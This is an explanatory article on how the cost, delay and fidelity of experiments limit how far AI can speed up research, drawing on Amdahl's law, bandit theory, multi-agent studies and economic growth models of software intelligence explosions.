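# How Experiment Cost and Feedback Delay Limit AI-Driven Research Acceleration

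## Cost, delay and the research loop

AI-driven research acceleration is faster scientific and technical discovery that results from AI systems doing part of the research. Current systems write code, propose hypotheses and interpret results, and a company can run many thousands of copies at once, which multiplies the thinking available to a project. In most fields, though, somebody also has to run experiments on a chip, in a test tube or on a patient, and these take money and time that extra thinking does not supply. How much faster a field can move depends on how much money and time its experiments take, and on how far better planning can reduce both.

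Research runs in a loop. Somebody forms an idea, designs a test, runs it and uses the result to choose the next idea. Writers on industrial research divide this loop into slightly different steps. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré) lists planning, setting up, running and analysing, while *Accelerating Learning by Experimentation* (Thomke, 2014) lists designing, building, running and analysing. Both cycles begin and end with thinking, and in between a physical process or a computation has to run.

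### A loop with an oven in it

*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, reports 144 experiments at Google in which a program called Vizier generated chocolate chip cookie recipes and people baked and ate the cookies. Vizier used Bayesian optimisation, fitting a statistical model to all the scores so far and picking the recipe with the largest expected improvement. The team mixed the dough, baked it for 14 minutes, let the cookies cool and served them to volunteers at about 4:20 on weekday afternoons. The volunteers filled in score forms, the scores went back into Vizier, and the loop started again. At Google's Pittsburgh office, 90 recipes took eight baking days.

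If a vastly more capable AI replaced Vizier and devised each recipe in a microsecond, the work would still take almost eight days, because baking would still take 14 minutes and the tasters would still arrive in the late afternoon. A better AI could help by needing fewer recipes. A system that knew more about butter and sugar might have found an excellent cookie in thirty tries instead of ninety. Researchers call this skill at choosing experiments research taste. AI therefore speeds up the ideas, design and analysis directly, but it speeds up testing only indirectly, by making fewer or cheaper tests sufficient.

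AI research has the same division. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its researchers' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Five of these consist mostly of thinking, coding and writing. The "run" phase also involves some labour, such as starting jobs and watching for crashes, and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now do part of it. But how long the computation takes still depends on the chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time at the company but still requires compute.

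In Anthropic's miniature example of a research loop, the company gives its model Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Each test is a computation, with no baking to wait for, so the loop can go as fast as the code runs. Most of the variation between fields lies between this example and the cookies.

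### Four properties of an experiment

The first property is *cost*, meaning what one informative test uses up in money, compute, materials, staff or patients. Bohn and Lapré point out that the heaviest costs tend to be the time of busy engineers and the production capacity that experiments take from other uses. For this reason, chip factories set quotas on experiments. A development project might get five ordinary batches of silicon wafers a week and two expedited ("hot") ones.

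*Delay* is the time between deciding on an experiment and having a usable result. A hot batch of wafers goes to the front of the queue at every machine, which roughly halves the delay but holds up everyone else's wafers. Even then, the result generally takes more than a month. Paying for priority shortens the delay only up to a point, because the physical process itself takes time.

With waits that long, a factory runs many experiments in parallel, perhaps fifty at once. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) explains that parallel tests finish sooner, but the project needs more of them because no test can use the results of the others running alongside it. The cookie team typically baked twelve recipes at a time, so Vizier had to generate all twelve before anyone had tasted the first. Baking one recipe per afternoon would have stretched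 the Pittsburgh work over ninety afternoons, while baking all ninety in one afternoon would have meant that no recipe could draw on the results of the others. *The makings of a smart cookie* (Golovin, 2017) reports that when the team later took the method to a small local bakery, 59 test batches took two months.

In serial experimentation, researchers need to see one result before designing the next experiment. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that in many fields even the best experts cannot work out the answer by thinking alone and have to proceed by trial and error. Extra equipment does little to shorten this process.

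*Fidelity* is how well the result of a cheap test predicts the result that matters. In the cookie experiment, the team moved from Pittsburgh to Google's headquarters in California, where they baked about a thousand cookies per recipe instead of twenty. They carried over what Vizier had learned, but it helped less than they had hoped. The model's ideal Pittsburgh cookie contained a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne pepper and 262 grams of sugar, while its ideal California cookie had almost no cayenne and 90 grams of sugar. Kochanski and colleagues could not say whether the difference came from the baking, the people or the setting (colleagues at an organised tasting in one place, a lunchtime dessert in the other). A good score in Pittsburgh did not reliably predict a good score in California.

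Improving the other properties of an experiment usually lowers its fidelity. Bohn and Lapré describe a ladder of places to experiment, which for a drug runs from equations, through test tubes and animals, up to people. Each step down makes experiments cheaper and quicker but less like treating a patient. Sometimes a step down loses very little fidelity. One steel company found that water flows much like molten steel, and tried out new equipment with scale models and water. But at Bekaert, a maker of steel wire, findings from the central research laboratory on average *slowed* learning in the factories, because the small-scale laboratory was too unlike a full production line. Bekaert ended up doing most of its experiments on a special line inside its home factory.

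Noise makes all the problems above worse. Two people score the same cookie differently, and one person scores it differently on a rainy day. The Pittsburgh tasters therefore began with a control cookie and rated the others against it. Each tasting produced about 31 forms, so individual tasters' quirks could partly cancel out. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the random error by √*n*, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many measurements.

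A web company can collect a large sample quickly. Bohn and Lapré report that Google could test a change to its search page on 1% of the relevant queries, collect as many as a million observations in a day, and reliably detect an improvement of one part in 10,000. A doctor testing a drug with a small benefit also needs a large sample, but has to find the patients. In practice, noise adds cost or delay, depending on which the experimenter can more easily accept.

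### From kernels to clinical trials

These properties combine very differently from one field to the next, and four kinds of test cover most of the range.

A **computing kernel** is a short routine that a larger program runs over and over, such as one that multiplies two tables of numbers. A programmer tests a new version by checking that its answers are right and timing it.

A **training run** is the computation that builds an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers step by step until the model does well on its training examples. Small trial runs need only a few chips. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

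A **wet lab** is a laboratory where people or robots handle physical materials such as cells, proteins and chemicals. Even in a well-planned experiment, cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish.

In a **clinical trial**, researchers give a treatment to volunteers and compare them with a control group of similar patients who get a placebo or another treatment. Without the control group, researchers couldn't tell the treatment's effect from what would have happened anyway.

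### Labour speedup and progress speedup

People who talk about AI making research "ten times faster" may mean either of two quantities. The *labour speedup* is how many times more cognitive work gets done, such as coding, analysis and design. The *progress speedup* is how many times faster the field advances. In the cookie kitchen, the recipe-writer that works in microseconds has an enormous labour speedup but a progress speedup barely above one.

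Real cases fall somewhere between that and a one-for-one gain. Where they fall depends on how much of the loop is waiting and how readily thinking can replace experiments. Economists study this substitution with models that treat labour and experiments as separate inputs to research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, works through a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. Under this formula, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double overall progress. The exact weights are open to dispute, but as long as experiments matter at all, overall progress speeds up by less than researcher productivity.

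Labour speedup is also ambiguous, because it can mean that researchers work faster or that there are more of them. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish ten dependent steps in the time one step used to take, which ten researchers at ordinary speed often can't do. Chan and colleagues add that a larger workforce may also duplicate work. Kwa's figure refers to speed, which is the more valuable of the two.

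Labour speedup is much easier to measure than progress speedup. A company can count lines of code or experiments started, though OpenAI, which publishes such counts, warns that the overall pace of its research probably won't keep up with them. Measuring progress speedup first requires a definition. Anthropic's safety policy contains a usable one, which Cotra summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Under this definition, the capabilities of AI models must improve, or look set to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The gain must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from growth in compute or other inputs. This second condition matters because AI companies keep adding chips, which alone might speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic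 in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to judge how far AI has sped up research there.

### Speedups that feed on themselves

Suppose a laboratory that studies soil bacteria buys a robot that prepares samples twice as fast as its current method. The laboratory works faster, but its pace then levels off because nothing it learns about bacteria improves the robot. Most research tools give one-off speedups like this, and each better robot from elsewhere would only add another.

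AI research is different because its product can do AI research. A better model writes better code and chooses better experiments, which helps produce a still better model. Anthropic uses *recursive self-improvement* for the extreme case of this process, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. A *software intelligence explosion* is a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

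Chip design already has this sort of feedback, since better computer chips have long run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues argue that a design tool helps an engineer, whereas an AI system can replace human labour in a growing share of the research, so each improvement speeds up a larger part of the next round. The AI loop also has a shorter delay, because a developer can use a new model to work on its successor almost at once, while a better chip has to be manufactured first.

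Using AI to improve AI does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field uses up its easy ones, and progress slows if each improvement takes more extra effort to find than the previous one supplied. The need for experiments also slows progress. When software improves and the chips stay the same, a company gets more or better AI researchers, but they all share the same hardware for their tests. The AI researchers also run on chips, so running more of them may leave less *experimental compute*, the computing power used to test ideas.

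People fall into two broad camps on how much the cost and delay of experiments will slow research. One camp expects experiments to cap the speedup soon. It argues that once automation makes coding and analysis nearly free, researchers will spend their days waiting for results, and progress will depend on the supply of chips, laboratory space or patients. The other camp believes that enough thinking can largely make up for scarce experiments, because better researchers choose more informative tests, learn more from small ones, make each test cheaper, and find some improvements by reasoning alone. Most people in either camp would accept that there is more room to do this in AI research than in medicine.

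Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop that brought together people with such opposing views. It produced no consensus, partly because each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. A bottleneck that one participant thought would last looked to another like a temporary fault that would soon disappear and allow a burst of progress.

For AI research, much of the disagreement is about fidelity, or how well small trials predict results at full size. If a trial on a few hundred chips reliably shows what will work on a hundred thousand, researchers can get much more out of a fixed stock of hardware by planning well. If ideas that succeed in small trials keep failing at full size, every serious idea needs an expensive test, and adding more researchers, however brilliant, makes little difference. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled and ask for more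 data.

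## Why waiting time caps the speedup

Suppose a research team spends 60% of each research loop waiting for experiments and 40% thinking, coding and writing, and AI makes that 40% a hundred times faster. If the old loop took 1 unit of time, the new one takes 0.6 + 0.4/100 = 0.604. The team therefore completes 1/0.604, or about 1.66, loops in the time one used to take.

The same steps work for any numbers. If waiting takes a share *w* of the loop and the rest runs *s* times faster, then

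speedup = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup rises towards a limit of 1/*w*. For this team the limit is 1/0.6, about 1.67. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. In the research loop, the part that stays slow is the experiment. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work, but treats human judgement on unfamiliar problems as the slow part.

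| Share of the loop spent waiting | Rest 2× faster | Rest 10× faster | Rest 100× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

When waiting takes up much of the loop, the first increases in thinking speed give most of the gain. If waiting takes 60% of the loop, making the thinking ten times faster gives a speedup of 1.56, and another factor of ten adds only 0.1. Halving the wait at that point would raise the speedup from 1.66 to about 3.3.

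The formula uses the waiting share from *before* the speedup. Afterwards, the team in the example spends 0.6/0.604, or 99%, of its time waiting. One can calculate from this later share that still faster thinking could add less than 1%, but not how much the team has already gained.

Engineers meet the same limit when they speed up only part of a computing system. *AI Tax* (2020) applies Amdahl's law to a data-centre application in which one stage, detection, spends 42% of its computing on AI. Chips that run the AI part 16 times faster would speed up the whole stage only 1.66 times, and even infinitely fast chips could speed it up only 1.74 times. A second stage, identification, spends 88% of its computing on AI and would run 5.6 times faster with the same 16-times-faster chips.

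### Chains of dependent tests

A team with enough money can run many experiments at once, which produces more results per month but may not finish the project sooner. Suppose a project needs twelve two-day tests in four groups of three, and the team can't design one group until it has seen the results of the group before. Running one test at a time takes 24 days, and running three at a time takes 8. More machines wouldn't shorten that, because the project has a chain of four tests that must happen in order. Planners call the longest such chain the *critical path*. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses the idea to measure teams of AI agents, comparing the time one agent would take to do every step in turn with the time along the critical path.

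Running every test that *might* come next can sometimes shorten the critical path. The number of extra tests depends on how many possibilities there are, and it is known exactly for a simple problem called *pointer chasing*. In one version, there are ten cabinets with a hundred drawers each. A slip in each drawer gives the number of the drawer to open in the next cabinet, and the goal is to start from a given drawer in the first cabinet and find the last slip. An assistant is sent to open a chosen set of drawers on each trip. With ten trips, the assistant needs to open only ten drawers. With nine, the assistant has to open all hundred drawers of one cabinet, for a total of 109. With a single trip, the total is 901. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, proved that no strategy does better in the worst case. With *k* cabinets of *m* drawers and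 *d* trips, the total is (*k* − *d*)*m* + *d*, so each trip saved requires opening *m* − 1 more drawers.

Running steps in parallel usually takes more extra work in research than in the cabinet example. The cabinets all exist from the start, so opening a whole cabinet covers every way the trail could enter it, and doing three steps at once takes 201 drawers. If each of a hundred possible results instead called for a different new experiment, doing three steps at once would take 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 experiments. Researchers often can't even list the possible next experiments until the previous result comes in.

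### When a few rounds are enough

Some problems need surprisingly few rounds of experiments. The best-studied are *bandit* problems. For example, a doctor has two treatments, doesn't know which is better, and wants as few patients as possible to get the worse one. Statisticians measure the loss as *regret*, the total benefit that patients missed because they didn't all get the better treatment. If the doctor sees each result before treating the next patient, the worst-case regret over *T* patients grows roughly as √*T*.

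*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies how much worse the doctor does when patients come in a few large batches and the results arrive only at the end of each batch. The method splits each batch evenly between the two treatments until the results show one clearly ahead, then gives that treatment to everyone after that. If neither is clearly ahead by the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the better average so far. With well-chosen batch sizes, the worst-case regret for *M* batches grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)).

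For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, that comes to 10,000 with one batch, 464 with two, 193 with three, 136 with four and 116 with five. Seeing each result before treating the next patient gives 100. Getting close to this sequential result for *T* patients takes about log₂(log *T*) batches, which is roughly four for a million patients and five for a trillion.

Perchet and colleagues also compared their method with UCB2, an established algorithm that uses many more batches, in simulations. With normally distributed outcomes and between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, their method had lower regret with five batches than UCB2 had with about fifty, although UCB2 generally had lower regret in the other simulations. For a study that checks patients six months after treatment, their method would take a year and a half, whereas UCB2 could need 56 batches and take 28 years.

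*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of treatments, and the required number of rounds still grows only as log log *T*. Its method tests all the remaining treatments equally and drops the clearly weak ones after each batch. Letting the experimenter choose each batch size after seeing earlier results hardly helps. In simulations with three treatments and 50,000 trials, four batches performed nearly as well as fully sequential testing.

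These results cover the worst case. A researcher who wants the lowest possible regret on easy problems, where one option is much better than the rest, needs more rounds, about log *T*. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that rounds beyond that number improve the result by at most a constant factor.

Related theory covers results that arrive late one by one, instead of in batches. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) measured the effect of delay on regret, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the best single option. They found that delay adds to regret when each option's true quality stays the same, and multiplies it when the payoffs can change arbitrarily. In the stable case, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reports that the added regret depends on how many results are outstanding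 and doesn't grow with the length of the study.

All of this theory counts bad choices and leaves out calendar time. Four rounds of a six-month test still take two years.

### When many rounds are unavoidable

Unlike a bandit problem, open-ended research doesn't start with a complete list of options. Mathematicians have found search problems in which even huge numbers of parallel tests can't replace sequential rounds of testing.

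*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) studies the problem of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with sharp creases, in *n* dimensions. It proves that, for up to roughly the cube root of *n* rounds, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than one that measures a single point per round, even if it can measure a huge number of points in each round (any fixed power of *n*). The remaining error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof uses surfaces built in layers, where a measurement reveals almost nothing about a layer until the algorithm has worked out the ones before it.

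Problems that look alike can need very different numbers of rounds. Suppose a planner is choosing from *N* items and each item adds less value as the collection grows, as with sensors whose coverage overlaps. Choosing a fixed number of items whose value is within a constant factor of the best possible takes only about log *N* rounds. But Chakrabarty, Chen and Khanna (2021), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds*, proved that finding the collection with the *least* value, for functions with the same diminishing-returns property, takes at least about *N*^(1/3) rounds when the number of tests is limited to a fixed power of *N*. For a million items, ignoring constants, the first problem takes about 20 rounds and the second at least about 100. Even with almost exponentially many tests, the number of rounds for the second problem must grow as some power of *N*.

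These lower bounds apply to the hardest cases. Real problems are often easier, partly because researchers already know something about them. Choosing among ten known settings for a machine is close to a bandit problem, and a few large batches should be enough. Working out why a new method failed, and what to try instead, is more like following the trail of drawers. Most projects include both kinds of work, so the share on the critical path needs to be measured in each field.

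In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team of four AI agents improved a small language model over 104 hours. They ran 500 jobs, often several at once. But every new best model after hour 21 combined training that several agents had done earlier, so the final result came from a series of steps that each depended on earlier ones.

### Duplicated work

Parallel researchers also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. In the *Athanor* experiment, all four agents were copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Within an hour they were all building on the same public collection of worked reasoning examples, and they tested few alternatives afterwards. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents in an existing research system that built the same software feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature,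 although one had posted a note claiming it.

Even without direct duplication, independent attempts give diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. For large numbers of attempts *N*, the gain grows only as √(2 ln *N*). *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks, including writing fast kernels and proving theorems, with 12 hours for each agent. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that a hundred did.

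Putting everyone on one team also has drawbacks. Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, is that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows with the square of the headcount. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Wang and colleagues found something similar with AI agents that shared a message board. A team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried very large teams. Ten separate teams of ten did 8% to 30% better than the single team of 100.

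Whether extra agents help depends heavily on the task. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a study of 260 configurations in which groups of agents scored from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent. *PACE* (2026) reports that groups gained on financial look-ups, which divide easily, and lost on software and planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four independent agents on the same total budget. The four scored 21% higher on a programming-contest problem but gained nothing on improving a five-minute training run for a small language model.

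Zhang and colleagues measured the time saved by spreading a fixed amount of AI computation over more agents, with a separate "advisor" agent handing out the experiments. Going from 1 agent to 15 sped up a kernel task 6.6 times and four software tasks 7.3 times on average. By Amdahl's formula, their timings imply that roughly 5% to 10% of the work couldn't be split, which would cap the speedup at between 10 and 20 times however many agents were added. The quality of the final result did not decline on the kernel task but varied on the others. On one software task, a single agent scored 97 points and 15 agents scored 90.

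### The supply of ways to work together

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, builds this limit into a theory of growth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The theory starts from a difference between production and research. Doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, because the owner can build a second copy, but doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

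Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line could let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*, meaning anything that helps people or AI systems divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. In Trammell's model, the scarcer of raw research inputs and parallelization technology limits the amount of effective research.

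Trammell thinks that for most of history, researchers have been scarcer than parallelization technology. Full automation could reverse that by multiplying AI researchers much faster than anyone learns to organise them. If parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If it falls behind them but improves faster than technology as a whole, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without causing sustained acceleration.

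AI researchers may be easier to organise than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results at once. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But their similarity also makes the copies think alike, as the four agents in *Athanor* did. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and expects developers eventually to train AI teams with more varied ways of thinking.

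Small experiments suggest that better organisation can take little extra computation. The advisor agent in Zhang and colleagues' system used less than 0.6% of the computation, and Wang and colleagues got their improvement just by splitting one big team into ten. Tan and colleagues found that agents stop making progress as their history builds up, and that periodically wiping every agent's memory and restarting from the best solution raised scores by an average of 10% compared with independent agents. These gains come from teams of 4 to 100 agents, though, and a company with automated research might run millions. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents one fixed problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording the number of agents at which adding more stops helping and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

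### When the waiting share changes

The weakest assumption in Amdahl's law is that *w* stays fixed. The formula describes a job of constant size, as *Which scaling rule applies to Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) points out, but researchers can change the job. A measured *w* may also include delays outside the experiment itself, such as queues for equipment or time spent passing results between people, and AI could remove some of these. But AI could also lengthen the queues and raise *w* if faster thinking leads to more experiments on the same machines.

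Choosing experiments better reduces the number of waits. If good judgement lets the team in the opening example reach its goal with a third of the experiments, waiting falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the speedup rises from 1.66 to 4.9. With the original number of experiments, tests that took a tenth of the time would cut waiting from 0.6 to 0.06 and raise the speedup to almost 16, as long as their results were correct.

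Zhou and colleagues report that there is no cheap substitute for a full test in *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The researcher has to train the model and then evaluate it, so the feedback delay is the sum of the two times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that in AI research generally, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really helped, and that tests of AI research skill tend to miss this delay.

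Stopping weak candidates early saves machine time, but it shortens the wait only if the early results fully answer the question. Suppose a team runs ten candidates in parallel for ten days each and drops the worst five after two days. It uses 60 machine-days instead of 100, but the remaining five still take ten days. Early results can also be misleading. On all four software tasks, Zhang and colleagues' system was behind its strongest rival after a quarter of the budget and ahead at the end, so dropping the trailing system then would have eliminated the eventual winner.

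Developers may be able to avoid the longest waits, such as those for the biggest AI training runs. Chan and colleagues note that a developer could keep improving one model through post-training without waiting for the next big run. They add that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

Researchers can also work on something else while they wait. John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems rather than just solve the old ones faster. In the opening example, a person who is busy for 40% of each loop could keep 2.5 projects going. After the speedup, thinking takes 0.004 of the original loop time and the whole loop takes 0.604, so one AI researcher could keep about 150 projects going. Each project still moves only 1.66 times faster, but the AI researcher finishes a hundred times as many projects as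 the person did. A field with many independent questions could therefore gain almost the full labour speedup if it could pay for a hundred times as many experiments.

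## Economic models of research that needs both thinking and experiments

Few fields could pay for a hundred times as many experiments just because AI had made thinking cheap. In most fields, AI would greatly increase the amount of thinking while the number of experiments stayed roughly the same. Economists study this situation with equations that relate research effort to technological progress and treat thinking and experiments as separate inputs.

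### The idea-production equation

The standard equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. It has a level of technology *A*, which could be the yield of a wheat field or the efficiency of an AI training method, and an amount of research effort *R*, which in Jones's version is just the number of researchers. The improvement in *A* each year is

improvement per year = *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

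The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *R*^λ / *A*^β

If β is above zero, a technology grows more slowly as it improves, unless research effort rises. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a technology that has become ten times better grows at a tenth of its old rate, and restoring the old rate takes a hundred times as many researchers. Real industries behave roughly like this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that fields from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

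Whether AI could escape this depends on why ideas get harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) discusses two explanations. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, and an AI that absorbs far more knowledge than a person might avoid this problem. The other is that researchers find the easy ideas first, in which case AI would still face the harder ideas that remain.

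### Adding experiments

The simplest way to put experiments into the equation is the *Cobb-Douglas* form, which multiplies the inputs together. With *E* for experiments and *L* for cognitive labour,

*R* = *E*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is the experiment share, meaning that running one per cent more experiments increases research effort by about α per cent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory divides its budget most efficiently, α also equals the fraction of research spending that goes to experiments.

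With equal shares (α = 0.5), 100 times the labour gives 10 times the research effort (√100), and 10,000 times the labour gives 100 times the effort. Effort has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in labour multiplies it by only about 3.2. Kwa's figure from the first section, in which researchers must become 3.5 times as productive to double progress, corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.55.

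Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use this form to estimate the initial speedup from fully automating AI research. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the labour. The faster thinking multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. With λ = 0.6, the extra copies multiply it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Together these give a speedup of about 15. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 after comparing several methods, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

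*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies Cobb-Douglas to technology as a whole, combining cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment. It suggests using labour's share of the whole economy to estimate the weight on cognitive labour. The choice of formula matters because, under Cobb-Douglas, a medical field with a fixed number of trial patients could progress at any speed if it added enough cognitive labour, which is hard to believe when trials take years.

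### A formula with a ceiling

The *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) form allows for a limit:

*R* = [α*E*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The new parameter ρ (rho) controls how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

σ describes how a cost-conscious buyer reacts to prices. If experiments become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, an efficient laboratory raises its ratio of experiments to researchers by σ per cent. When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and each input becomes a bottleneck if the other grows without it.

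To find the ceiling, measure both inputs in units of today's amounts, so that *E*, *L* and *R* all start at 1. Hold *E* at 1 and let *L* grow. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a large number raised to a negative power is tiny. The labour term disappears from the brackets and leaves

ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could not raise research effort beyond 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7 times today's level without more experiments. The table applies the formula to equal shares.

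| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 10,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law. Setting ρ to −1 and *E* to 1 turns the CES formula into 1/(α + (1 − α)/*L*), which is the waiting-time formula with α in place of the waiting share *w*. Amdahl's law treats the number of experiments per discovery as fixed. The rows above describe research in which extra thinking can replace some experiments, for example by choosing better ones.

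For tenfold labour, the rows from 0 to −0.4 give similar values, between 2.4 and 3.2, so a laboratory that measured its progress after such an increase would have trouble telling a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling. The rows differ clearly only at labour multiples that no laboratory has yet tried.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the experiment share, α. With ρ = −0.2, it is about 410 when α = 0.3 and about 6 when α = 0.7.

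If ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and neither input is essential. Aghion and colleagues consider this case unrealistic for research, because accumulating equipment would then cause explosive growth even without automation.

### Objections to the ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how sceptics use the formula. Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which implies that, with the present stock of chips, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today. Other estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, implying ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

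Forethought, a research organisation, thinks these figures are too low for AI research. One objection is that the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two in the underlying studies, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers but not of having smarter or faster ones, which probably matters more in research than in a factory.

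Forethought also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce can't use the new workers well at first, but its managers eventually find methods that suit the larger workforce. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could adjust in days or weeks. That assumes the adjustment consists mostly of thinking. If a laboratory has to try out new ways of working, those trials will use the same scarce chips.

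The strongest objection to this ceiling is that *E* can grow in AI research even when the number of chips is fixed, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. *E* then grows along with *L*, and the ceiling no longer applies. How much this helps depends on how well the extra experiments, which are small, predict results at larger scale.

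Forethought concludes that ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a compute shortage is therefore unlikely to stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. It defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%. But research effort still varies widely across that range of ρ. With a thousand times today's labour, it is about 10 times today's level at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0).

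Direct evidence hasn't settled the value of σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from AI companies and estimates σ at either 2.58 or about −0.10, depending on how it measures experiments.

### Weak links

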